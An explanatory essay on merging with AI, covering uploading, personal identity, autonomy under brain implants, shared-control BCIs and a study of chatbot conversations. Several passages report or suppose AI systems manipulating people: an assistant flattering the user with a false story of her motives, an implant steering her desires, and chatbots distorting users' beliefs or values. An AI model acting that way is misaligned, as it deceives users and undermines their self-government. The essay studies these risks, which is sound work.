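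A healthy person can also wait for better evidence, although cheerful messages from people who have already uploaded wouldn't help, because the uploads would send the same messages whether or not they were conscious. Someone with a month to live can't wait and has very little to lose, so the wager points towards uploading unless she is almost certain it would fail. The exception is if a conscious upload might be miserable and unable to leave, which could be worse than death.

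The chance of success also depends on whether the conscious upload would be *her*. Schneider is convinced it would only be a double. But she told Horgan that if a brain tumour had left her a month to live, she might take a leap of faith and try some brain chips.

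## Would the person who merges survive?

Even if the artificial parts work and the resulting mind is conscious, the solicitor might not survive, because the experiences could belong to somebody else. If she bought Merge, the imaginary clinic's five-year move to the cloud, someone with her memories would thank the staff at the end. She would have gained a much longer life if that person is still her, but otherwise she would have paid the clinic to end her life, and the person thanking the staff wouldn't know. Turner and Schneider say that knowingly giving up something essential to who she is would be tantamount to suicide.

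A person does not survive merely because someone exactly like her does. Chalmers (2014) points out in *Mind Uploading* that if someone killed him and spared a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, he would still be dead.

### What makes her the same person?

On one traditional view, who someone is depends on a further fact that her body and psychology do not settle, such as having a particular soul. On this view, the solicitor cannot partly survive the operation, because whoever wakes up is either her or somebody else.

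On biological theories, a person's survival depends on her living body, or on her brain in particular. On psychological theories, she survives as long as overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect her to someone later, with each stage caused by the one before. Advocates of psychological theories disagree about what kind of cause counts. The wide version accepts any cause, including a scanner, while the narrow version requires the same brain, or at least the same continuing hardware, to carry the chain. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, calls the narrow version arguably the standard view.

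Many transhumanists prefer patternism, which holds that a person is the pattern of information processing in their brain, whatever material carries it. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water is always new. Some philosophers follow the Buddha or David Hume in denying that there is a self. On their view, experiences occur without anyone having them, so there is nobody to survive.

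| Theory | Constant reliance on an external AI | BCI | Gradual replacement | Uploading from a scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soul or further fact | Survives | Almost certainly survives | Nobody could tell | Nobody could tell |
| Living body | Survives | Survives | Survives if the body stays alive | Dies if the process destroys the body |
| Brain | Survives | Survives | Dies when too little of the brain is left, unless the new parts count as brain | Dies if the scan destroys the brain |
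| Psychological continuity | Survives | Survives, unless the device transforms her memory and character | Survives if the chain holds and, on the narrow version, the hardware counts as the same | Survives on the wide version if there is only one copy; dies on the narrow version |
| Patternism | Survives | Survives, unless the device changes the pattern too much | Survives if the pattern does | Survives, but so might a second copy |
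| No self | There was nobody to survive | The same | The same | The same |

The theories hardly disagree about chatbots or today's implants, but they disagree a great deal about Merge, and so do philosophers. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological view, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact copy out of new matter. Overall, 38% called this survival and 31% called it death. Among those with a psychological view, 67% called it survival and 22% death, while among those with a biological view, 12% called it survival and 70% death.

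In a larger 2020 survey of a wider group of philosophers, 40% answered death and 35% answered survival. Some of them also answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and about twice as many chose death as survival.

### One scan, two people

In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour that could kill him at any moment. A company offers to copy the configuration of his brain into an android, which will take over his possessions and legal identity. He lies in the scanning tube looking forward to his new life. Then a doctor tells him the scan is finished and he can come out. Jake still has the tumour, and the android has his memories and a healthy future.

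Susan Schneider uses the story to argue against patternism in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. If having Jake's pattern were enough to be Jake, the man and the android would both be Jake. But one of them can die while the other lives, so they are two people, just as identical twins are. Having the right pattern therefore can't be enough.

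Perhaps a person also has to follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who climbs out of the tube has followed one since birth, and he continues along it when the company sends him to a colony on the moon. For the android to be Jake, Jake would have had to jump instantly from the tube to another body. This requirement gives the natural answer, that the man is Jake, but it also means that nobody survives by uploading, because the jump would be needed even if the scan killed the original. As Schneider points out, a company that admitted this could sell uploading only to people who wanted a replacement for themselves.

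The requirement is harder to apply to Merge. If the clinic put all its chips inside the solicitor's skull, her path would be as continuous as anyone's. But the clinic moves her mental functions to the cloud, and it isn't obvious what a continuous path would be for a mind spread over several data centres. The clinic could also run a second copy of her mind there, and the two copies would be in the same position as Jake and the android.

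Turner and Schneider also attack the comparison with software that makes patternism attractive. A program is abstract, like an equation, whereas the solicitor has a location and her thoughts make things happen. A patternist could answer that she is one particular run of the program, but a run on a second computer would then be a second person.

Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, accepts part of this. He distinguishes a type from its tokens, such as a novel from its printed copies. Uploading loses the token but saves the type, and he argues that saving the type may be worth that loss. This makes sense for novels, because a reader doesn't mind which copy is destroyed as long as one is left, but the solicitor has more reason to mind because she is the token that would be lost.

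### Parfit: why identity might not matter

The philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought people worry too much about whether the survivor would be them. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) explains Parfit's reasoning with two imaginary operations.

In the half-brain upgrade, surgeons replace half of the solicitor's brain with powerful silicon circuits. Somebody will wake up with the other half and many of her traits. Parfit thought there need not be a definite answer to whether that person is her, though it seems there must be. He thought a definite answer would require something like an indivisible soul, and he didn't believe in souls.

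Parfit thought persons were more like nations in this respect. We can ask whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. Once we know what happened to its people, territory, culture and government, there is nothing left to discover, and we can only decide how much continuity to require before we call it the same nation. If the solicitor's survival is like this, the line between her and somebody else is partly arbitrary, and he argued that nothing important could depend on where we draw it.

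The double upload raises a different problem for the psychological theory. If the clinic transfers her mind only to Computer 1, then under the theory she can now be the upload on Computer 1. But if the clinic also transfers her mind to Computer 2, the uploads can't both be her, because they are not the same person, and neither has a better claim than the other. It seems that neither is her, so in Parfit's preferred version of the theory, psychological continuity amounts to identity only if it doesn't branch.

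On this view, if the technicians run the transfer twice by mistake, the solicitor ceases to exist, even though the upload on Computer 1 is exactly as it would have been after a single transfer. Parfit asked "how can a double success be a failure?" and concluded that identity is not what matters. If one upload would have been as good as ordinary survival, a second one can't make the outcome as bad as death. Rather than identity, she has reason to care about somebody having her memories and carrying out her plans, which will happen whether there is one upload or two.

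Parfit thought this kind of continuity deserved less concern than people normally feel for their own future, and even less as the connections weaken. He found this consoling because, if there is no deep fact about who survives, death means only that later experiences won't be connected in certain ways to present ones.

### Weir's dilemma

People who recommend becoming posthuman usually present it as a way to escape death and enjoy a better life. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is written as if from the reader's "Possible Future Self". Elsewhere he argues that the technology is morally urgent because 150,000 people die every day without it. If Parfit was right, this appeal makes sense only if there is a deep further fact about who survives.

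But when transhumanists explain why the upload would be *you*, they usually assume that there is no deep self. The Transhumanist FAQ, for instance, describes a widely accepted position on which you survive as long as your memories, values and other information patterns last and your earlier stages help to cause the later ones. Weir objects that transhumanists can't consistently rely on a deep self to explain why anyone should want the upgrade and then deny that it exists to explain how anyone could get it.

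One response is to accept that people are nothing more than certain continuities but argue that survival still matters. Weir considers three philosophers who might support this argument. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but has never cared about solids with six square faces. When he learns that this is what cubes are, he should start valuing such solids rather than stop loving cubes. In the same way, someone who learns that survival is only unbranched psychological continuity should start valuing that continuity.

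Weir answers with the example of someone who treasures an amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. She is right to value it less. He thinks that giving up a deep self is more like this, because it changes what we took a person to be. That seems fair for somebody who cared about having a soul. But the solicitor may never have thought about souls, and if she mostly wants her children to have their mother and her clients to have their lawyer, giving up a deep self might change little for her. Sosa also has to accept that the second upload in Parfit's example would be as bad as death, which is hard to believe.

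Mark Johnston avoids that result by arguing that identity is what matters in ordinary life, but that in bizarre cases we can reasonably extend our self-concern to people who aren't us, such as both uploads. Weir replies that transhumanists are recommending exactly these cases. If a clinic told the solicitor not to worry about ceasing to exist in a double upload, it would struggle to sell the single upload as an escape from death.

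David Lewis held that if the solicitor's mind is going to branch, two people have existed all along. They share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they divide, and both survive the upload. Wanting to survive and wanting psychological continuity would then be the same desire.

Parfit found a case where a person can have psychological continuity without surviving. If somebody destroys Computer 2 after the double upload, the person whose later life was on Computer 2 dies, even though the survivor on Computer 1 is psychologically continuous with her earlier self. This would satisfy a desire for continuity but not a desire to survive. Lewis conceded that on his theory people in this position can rationally want only continuity. He also admitted that the amount of continuity needed to count as one person was more or less arbitrary.

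The dilemma may still prove less than Weir suggests. If there is no deep self, the solicitor doesn't have one in ordinary life either, so she can't have the deep kind of survival that the advertisements seem to promise, whether or not she uploads. Her reason for taking her blood pressure tablets would be that somebody with her memories and plans should exist next year. If that is a good enough reason to take the tablets, it could also be good enough for uploading when her brain is failing.

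Weir expects that few people would settle for continuity, and says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy than through replicas that aren't him. He also argues that anyone who does value continuity should favour enhancements that change her as little as possible. That is a good argument against turning into a godlike being, but a much weaker one against an upload that reproduces the person as she was.

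Bostrom once suggested that it might be satisfactory if parts of us flourished in someone who no longer counted as the same person. A transhumanist could argue for merging on this basis without promising survival, but Weir thinks the argument would face the same two problems. It would also have to depend on the value of successors who are not us.

### Could she get there one step at a time?

A transhumanist could instead keep the idea of a deep self and argue that it would survive the procedure. Chalmers offers an argument that might support this. He had already used gradual replacement to argue that a silicon brain would be conscious, and here he uses it to argue that the person would survive. In his example, a man called Dave has 1% of his brain replaced each month by a silicon circuit that does exactly what the tissue did.

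1. The person after each month's operation is the same person as before it.
2. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
3. So the person with an entirely silicon brain after 100 months is Dave.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can kill someone. If the surgeons worked even more gradually, the loss of a single neuron would have to be fatal. Chalmers points out that everyday neural death might then be killing us without our knowing. He then imagines the surgeons working faster, finishing in hours, then minutes, then seconds. He finds it hard to see why speed should matter in principle, so perhaps Dave would survive instant uploading too.

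Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion, and it resembles Jake's story. Suppose a scan creates a digital copy of Dave, called DigiDave, and leaves Dave's brain unharmed. It is natural to say that the biological man is still Dave and DigiDave is not. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the biological man would turn DigiDave into Dave. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain all at once. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and he would be happy to do it himself.

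Weir objects that surviving the first step doesn't guarantee surviving the ninetieth. He thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, because people survive comparable head injuries. But it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, the chips do the neurons' work, but he says this helps only if doing the same work is enough to preserve the person, which the argument was supposed to prove.

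The Lego example shows that small steps aren't enough by themselves. But a Lego brain would stop supporting thought well before the last brick, while the silicon one never would, so it's still unclear when Dave could have died. Chalmers puts most weight on this continuity. He argues that if consciousness continues from moment to moment, it forms a single stream, and the original person survives.

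Corabi and Schneider, whose objection Weir adopts, reply that there could be experience at every moment without the same person having it. The early experiences might be the solicitor's and the later ones might belong to an AI that had replaced her. Nobody would notice the change. Her family would be convinced that she was still there, but a good enough replica would convince them too.

If people are nothing more than psychological continuity, this story describes no real change, since the memories and plans carry on as before. But anyone who believes in a deep self would see a real danger that no test could rule out. Some transhumanists hope a superintelligent AI could tell whether the person had survived. Weir doubts it, because on this view all the physical and psychological facts leave the question open, and more computing power wouldn't help without new data about what souls do. He adds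 that transhumanists have only technology to rely on, while religious believers can trust God to bring them safely into the next life.

### Does the speed matter?

Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, whose argument Weber sets out, think that the speed of replacement makes no difference to whether the person survives. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take around 1,000 days. The surgeons could speed this up little by little until they replaced every neuron at once, and no particular speed seems a plausible point at which the person would stop surviving. Replacing every neuron at once hardly differs from scanning a brain and building an artificial one a short distance away. They conclude that a person would survive both gradual replacement and scanning, or neither.

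Weber replies that this can't be right for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a few worn parts at each service, the customer gets her own car back, but if it scraps every part and builds the same model out of new ones, she gets a different car. He explains the difference by saying that an object lasts when its own earlier states produce its later ones, which philosophers call immanent causation. A new part that has worked alongside the old ones for long enough becomes part of the object and then helps to produce its later states.

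He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part changes per unit of time, 97% of the parts at work at any moment are established. If ten change, only 70% are. We can apply the same sum to the solicitor by assuming that a chip takes three months to become an established part of her brain:

established share = 1 − (share replaced each month × 3)

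| Length of the whole process | Share of the brain replaced each month | Established share while the work goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1.7% | 95% |
| One year | 8.3% | 75% |
| Six months | 16.7% | 50% |
| All at once | 100% | None |

The formula stops applying once the whole process takes less than three months, because no new part has time to become established before the last old one goes. The three-month figure is invented. Nobody knows how long a chip would take to become part of a brain, or how large the established share would have to be. Weber accepts that in borderline cases it may be indeterminate whether someone survives, and admits this is much harder to accept for a person than for a car. He doesn't claim to have proved that gradual replacement is safe, but he would choose it over the alternatives.

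His argument gives the solicitor some reason to prefer the five-year procedure to the weekend one, if she thinks her survival depends on the same hardware continuing. The slower procedure would not protect her if the clinic gradually built a silicon brain in her skull and then copied it to its servers in one go, because that last step would be an ordinary scan and copy.

### When small changes add up

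The arguments about gradual uploading assume that each chip only does what the neurons it replaced did. Merge is also supposed to improve the solicitor, so she would be changing as well as moving onto chips.

The philosopher Thomas Reid described a similar problem in the 18th century. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, grows up to capture an enemy flag as a young officer, and ends his career as a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If remembering someone's experiences makes you that person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. Modern psychological theories avoid the contradiction by counting overlapping chains of psychological connections, which make the general the same person as the boy. But an unbroken chain can have almost no direct connection between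 its two ends.

Suppose that each month of Merge preserves 95% of the solicitor's existing memories, plans and traits, and that the losses are spread evenly over old and new ones. The share of the original ones left after 60 months is:

0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.046, or a little under 5%

The customer's friends might notice little difference from one month to the next. After five years, she might have no interest in them, her work or the reasons she bought the package. At a loss of 5% a year, ordinary life would take 60 years to change her as much.

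If identity is all-or-nothing, then sixty steps that each preserve the solicitor must preserve her overall, by the same logic as in Dave's case. Someone who thinks she is gone at the end must either say she died at a particular step or drop identity and say survival comes in degrees. On that view, she might largely survive from month to month but hardly at all over the whole five years. Chalmers finds degrees of survival counterintuitive, and thinks it reasonable to hold that a person survives even a complete overhaul of the mind, as long as there is reasonable psychological continuity at every stage.

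He may be right about survival, but the solicitor might still have little reason to want the result. Bostrom's comparison with growing up doesn't help much, because the solicitor, unlike a child, has several settled commitments to betray and may be buying the package partly for their sake. Monthly check-ups wouldn't offer much protection, because each would compare her only with the month before, and the person judging the results would already have changed. It would be safer for her to write down at the start which commitments she was not prepared to lose, and have someone else keep the list.

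### Deciding without knowing

A clinical trial could show whether Merge was medically safe but not whether its customers survived, because a person and her upload would behave alike and give the same answers about who they were. Turner and Schneider therefore recommend "metaphysical humility" and suggest that regulators require clinics to tell customers about the dispute over personal identity. They model this on genetic testing, for which many American medical centres require patients to meet a counsellor first.

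They also advise people who think the brain view may be correct not to replace parts of their brains. AI components could support working tissue instead, and biological treatments could extend its life. This would avoid much of the risk, though some enhancements might change a person too much even if they left every neuron in place.

In Agar's wager, a healthy person needed uploading to have at least a 4% chance of success if medicine stayed like today's. Success now requires both that the upload is conscious and that it is her. If she thinks an upload has a 50% chance of being conscious, and a 20% chance of being her if it is conscious, the chance that uploading works is 10%. This is still above 4%, but far below the 80% she would need if medicine greatly extended her life. If Parfit was right, though, there may be no hidden fact about whether the upload is her, and the 20% may be meaningless.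 She would instead have to decide how much she cares that somebody like her will exist.

### Implants and the story of a life

Nobody seriously doubts that Noland Arbaugh is the same individual he was before he received his Neuralink implant. When people with implants say their identity has changed, they usually don't mean that they have literally become someone else. In *Human Identity and Bioethics* (2005), the philosopher David DeGrazia distinguishes numerical identity, or being the same individual over time, which he explains biologically, from narrative identity, which is a person's own sense of who she is and how the parts of her life fit together. An implant could disrupt a person's narrative identity without changing her numerical identity.

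DeGrazia argues that a deliberate change can be authentic if it is part of a project of self-creation that the person honestly and autonomously makes her own. A shy person who became more outgoing after an operation might say she had become the person she wanted to be. Another patient might have the same operation with the same result and feel that a stranger had taken over. Theories of numerical identity would treat the two cases alike, but narrative identity lets us describe the difference. Some patients' reports of feeling changed by their implants make more sense in these terms.

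In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Marya Schechtman argues that people make themselves the persons they are by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. Psychological connections are not enough unless the person also makes sense of them. The story may be largely unspoken, but the person has to be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it has to fit the facts.

How we judge memory devices depends on which theory of identity we accept. On the psychological continuity theory, a device that recovers lost memories strengthens the connections that keep someone the same person, so Otto's notebook may be helping him to survive. On the narrative view, more depends on how he uses it. Turner and Schneider discuss SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck that takes pictures at intervals or when its sensor detects a change. Someone then edits the pictures into a visual record of the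 wearer's life. If the record helps her tell her own story, it may strengthen her narrative identity. If she simply accepts the finished story, the account of her life is less her own.

An AI assistant could take over much more of this work than a camera can. It might tell the solicitor that she took a difficult case because she cares about tenants' rights, when she really took it for the fee. If she accepted the flattering version, her story would no longer fit the facts. She might also start choosing cases to match that version, which could be good for tenants but would let the assistant determine what kind of lawyer she became.

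Narrative identity doesn't help her decide whether to buy Merge, because an upload could tell her life story as sincerely as she could. It is more useful for thinking about the implants and assistants people already have, where the person plainly survives but may lose her say in who she becomes.

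## Would a merged person still make their own choices?

The solicitor could survive a merger, stay conscious and enjoy her life while an AI decided how she spent it. She would have lost her autonomy, perhaps without noticing. If a device worked on her motives directly, she might regard the resulting motives as her own. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomy also requires that motives not come from manipulative or distorting outside forces.

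### An implant that changes what she wants

Suppose the solicitor has spent ten years acting for tenants. Her implant recommends a move to a firm that acts for landlords, and within a week she wants to go and is glad that she wants to. Nobody threatens her, and she tells a friend who asks that she has never felt surer of anything.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. One addict takes a drug while wishing he could resist his craving, and another is delighted with his. Frankfurt thought the second addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have resisted it. The solicitor is in much the same position, since she wants to move and approves of wanting to. Frankfurt later wrote that it makes no difference what caused someone to identify with a desire, so on his view the choice is hers.

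This is hard to accept, because the implant produced her approval as well as her desire. Asking whether she approves of being glad doesn't help, because the implant could produce that approval too. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who came up in the debate about fused minds) also thought autonomy involved reflecting on one's desires, but he required the reflection to be independent. She remains autonomous if an influence improves her critical faculties, as a good education does, but not if it subverts them, as the implant does.

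John Christman looks at how she came to have the desire. In a 1991 paper he proposed, roughly, that a desire is her own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Someone could show her the implant's log and see whether she objects, though the implant could also make her relaxed about the log. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, points out that accounts of this kind don't count endorsement under conditions that effectively prevent reflection, so she would have to read the log with the implant switched off.

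An implant can change someone's desires and still pass Christman's test. If the solicitor hates running but asks for an implant that will make her enjoy it, because her doctor is worried about her heart, she will probably be satisfied when she reads that log.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to plan a life, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. To illustrate a lack of options, he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit where he has enough food but can decide little except when to eat and sleep. The solicitor has plenty of options, since the tenants' firm would take her back tomorrow, but she lacks independence if the implant's maker designed it to steer her. It is less clear what Raz's account implies if a malfunction caused the change.

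Relational accounts, developed mostly by feminist philosophers, hold that autonomy depends partly on a person's relationships and social position. Stoljar (2024), in *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, explains that early feminist writers distrusted the concept because it seemed to promote a "masculinist" ideal of the person. Many later writers kept the concept but revised that ideal. Marina Oshana requires that people have real power over the important parts of their lives, even if they are content without it. Andrea Westlund requires that they be ready to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. If the solicitor's friend asks what will happen to her old clients, and the question can still trouble her, that is a good sign that she meets Westlund's requirement. If the implant restores her certainty whenever she has doubts, she can recite an answer but can't really respond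 to the question.

| Account | What makes a choice her own | Is the move to the landlords' firm her own choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | She wants to be moved by the desire that moves her | Yes |
| Gerald Dworkin | She endorses the desire after reflection that nothing has subverted | No |
| Christman | She would not resist the way she came by the desire, if she could reflect on it properly | No, if she would object with the implant off |
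| Raz | She has adequate options and nobody coerces or manipulates her | No, if the maker is steering her; unclear if the device malfunctioned |
| Relational | Her relationships and social position let her direct her life and answer for it | Doubtful, unless she can question the implant and get rid of it |

Frankfurt's answer differs from the others, but it has some merit, because everybody's values come from somewhere and most people never chose their upbringing. The other accounts must explain how the implant differs from a friend who persuades her to make the same move. Perhaps the difference is that the friend gives her reasons she can examine and reject, whereas the implant changes her mind whether or not there are reasons to.

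### Sharing the controls

No existing device can do what this implant does. The systems that now combine a person with an AI mostly leave the person's desires alone and share the work of carrying them out, which engineers call shared control. The AI predicts what the user is trying to do and mixes its own command with theirs. According to *Learning Arbitration for Shared Autonomy* (2019), a common way of mixing them is a linear combination:

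action = (1 − a) × user command + a × AI command

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. In the version that Dragan and Srinivasa describe in *Assistive Teleoperation*, it changes with the situation.

Imagine a paralysed man steering a robotic arm, where positive numbers move it towards a cup. He has changed his mind about the drink and wants the arm to stay still, so his command is 0. The AI still predicts that he wants the cup and commands 10. If a is 0.7, the result is:

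(1 − 0.7) × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

The arm sets off for the cup at 70% of the speed the AI asked for, although he asked it to do nothing. He could try to pull it back. If his strongest command is −10, the results for different weights are:

| Weight on the AI (a) | He commands 0 | He pulls back as hard as he can (−10) | He wants the cup too (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | −4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
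| 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

Once a is above 0.5, he can't stop the arm at all. He might not notice, because the arm behaves the same at every weight as long as the AI's command matches his, as the last column shows. He could use it for months before discovering that he has no veto.

Choosing the weight is difficult. A user study in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) indicated that it should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is. Relying on confidence makes sense when the user's signal is noisy, but it could give the least influence to the people whose brains are hardest to read, and a sudden change of mind may look like noise. A separate stop command that overrides the mixture would handle the worst cases.

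It would not help the solicitor, though, because her implant changes the user command itself. The device has made her want 10, so she commands 10. Even if a is 0 and she has a perfect stop button, she gets what the implant recommended and never presses the button.

### Who moved the cursor?

Lee, Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran the best recent test of an AI copilot for a BCI. They described it in a 2024 preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, and published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Four people steered a cursor while wearing a cap that records brain activity through the scalp. Three had no disability and steered by moving their hands and feet, while the fourth, a man with paralysed legs, steered by trying to move them. Each person had to move the cursor to one of eight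 targets on a screen and hold it there for half a second.

Nobody told the copilot which target was the right one. It observed the cursor's position and the movement decoded from the cap, estimated which of nine places the person was heading for (the eight targets and the centre), and pulled the cursor that way. The two contributions combined like this:

cursor velocity = 0.6 × user's velocity + 0.3 × copilot's velocity

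The weights here are fixed and don't add up to 1, so the designers could give the copilot more weight without giving the user less. In the earlier formula, any weight added to the AI is taken from the user. If the user commands 0 and the copilot commands 10, the cursor moves at 3, and the user can cancel that with a command of 5 in the opposite direction. The weights alone don't determine who has more influence, because the copilot pulls harder as the cursor gets close to a likely target.

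According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the published results show that the copilot increased the rate of hitting targets 2.1-fold for the participants without a disability and 3.9-fold for the paralysed man. The preprint's timing data are more useful for deciding who acted. With the copilot, people were not significantly quicker to touch the target for the first time, but the median time they then spent trying to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. The participants picked the target and mostly got the cursor there themselves, and the copilot did the final positioning. It seems fair to say that the participants hit the targets, much as a driver with power-assisted brakes still stops the car.

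The robotic arm is a harder case. A camera located four blocks and four crosses on a table, and the paralysed participant had to put each block on the right cross in order. He steered the arm, but it picked up or put down a block by itself whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of a suitable spot. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that he finished in about six and a half minutes with the AI and couldn't do the task without it. In a simpler test with one block at a time, he succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with the AI and none of 32 without it, according to the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025).

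He chose where the arm went, and the software did all the grasping. On an early trial, the arm missed the block he was supposed to collect and picked up a different one. It would be odd to say he took the wrong block on purpose, or even that he took it. He was still responsible for the task in a looser sense, because he could see the mistake and put the block back.

There were only four participants, and the researchers did not continue with two other paralysed volunteers because their attempted leg movements were too hard to decode. The tasks also had very few possible goals, so once the copilot had identified the top-left target as the person's goal, there was almost nothing left to decide. When the solicitor's assistant correctly infers that she wants to write to a client, it still has to choose among thousands of possible letters, and that choice may matter more than the decision to write.

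Lee and colleagues warn that sharing control may reduce the user's autonomy and cause frustration. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites evidence that users preferred more control even though a highly autonomous system could outperform them. A designer who measured only speed and accuracy would take control away from people who wanted to keep it.

### Feeling in control

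Those users noticed that they had lost control, and it bothered them. Other people may not notice, because the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, can be wrong. In a 2009 study, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt an urge to move a hand or their lips, and with a stronger current some believed they had moved even though no muscle had. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move, but they firmly denied it.

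A BCI user's feeling of control seems to depend heavily on what they see. In a 2015 experiment by Evans and colleagues, volunteers steered a cursor by imagining movements, and the researchers sometimes altered what appeared on the screen. The volunteers' feeling of control matched the cursor on the screen more closely than it matched their actual control. A good copilot makes the cursor go where the user intended, so it could increase the user's feeling of control while doing more of the work. Asking people whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are.

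### What patients with implants report

Some patients have lived with an implanted AI that advises them. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the 15 people who had received an experimental implant for epilepsy. The device learned which patterns in each person's brain activity tended to come before a seizure, and a handheld unit warned them with lights and sounds so they could take medication or get somewhere safe. The device never stimulated the brain or acted for them.

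Four of the six patients felt more confident and in control. One could play cricket again. Another, Patient 6, could bathe and bake without fear, and said of the implant, "it became me, [...] with this device I found myself". Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

Patient 3 had never thought of herself as an epileptic, but now the device kept beeping and showing red. She said it made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became very depressed. The information may have been accurate and useful, and she was free to disregard it. A theory of autonomy that considered only whether the device had overridden her decisions would miss what went wrong.

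Gilbert and colleagues say their findings don't generalise to a larger population. The interviews are evidence of how people felt, and Patient 6's feeling that nothing could stop her might have been a distortion.

Deep brain stimulation comes closer to the implant in the thought experiment because it delivers current to the brain through surgically implanted electrodes, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. In a 2006 study by Michael Schüpbach and colleagues, 19 of 29 Parkinson's patients said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation, although their movement had improved. In a separate study of 17 patients, cited by Gilbert and colleagues, those who had felt more alienated by their illness before the operation felt more estranged from themselves afterwards.

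Nobody knows how common such changes are. In 2018 Gilbert and two other colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles, found that philosophers' claims about changes in personality and autonomy rested on very few first-hand studies, and suggested that the field had overstated the changes. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also alter personality, so a patient who feels different after surgery may be reacting to a lower dose or to the progress of the illness. But studies may also miss cases of estrangement, because researchers are unlikely to hear about it unless they ask.

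In 2014 Dutch doctors described a man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and some months later developed a passion for the singer Johnny Cash. He had previously liked the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and Dutch songs, and he went back to them when the stimulator's battery ran down. The case shows that such a change is possible, though not how often it happens. He was entirely happy with his new taste, and on Frankfurt's account it was his own. Raz's objection to manipulation doesn't apply, because nobody intended the change. It also did no harm, so it is easy to dismiss, but the same effect on someone's politics or marriage would be much more disturbing.

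### Does ordinary AI use weaken self-government?

A chatbot can affect what people believe, value and do without stimulating their brains. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They count an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values.

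In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her into ranking the economy above nature. Or she might know what she thinks, ask the AI to write her public comment because she is busy, and submit something that doesn't express her position.

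A chat transcript rarely reveals the user's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example whether a user was handing over decisions that depended on values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

| What they measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
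| Signs that the user had adopted and acted on a false belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Some users asked for romantic messages dozens of times in one conversation, got advice on how many hours to wait before sending them, and appeared to send them word for word. The researchers report that a few came back regretful, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

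Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also gave high ratings when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but low ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. Asking people whether they endorse what happened is therefore an unreliable way to protect their autonomy. Although people can resent a message that didn't sound like them, they can't resent adopting a false belief until they realize it is false.

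The study has serious limits. It covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow what a person does next. It counts regret only if the user typed it into the chat, so its figures for actual harm are probably too low. The ratings are imperfect, though more than 95% fell within one step of a human's. In a separate sample of conversations rated by users, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the models changed or the users did.

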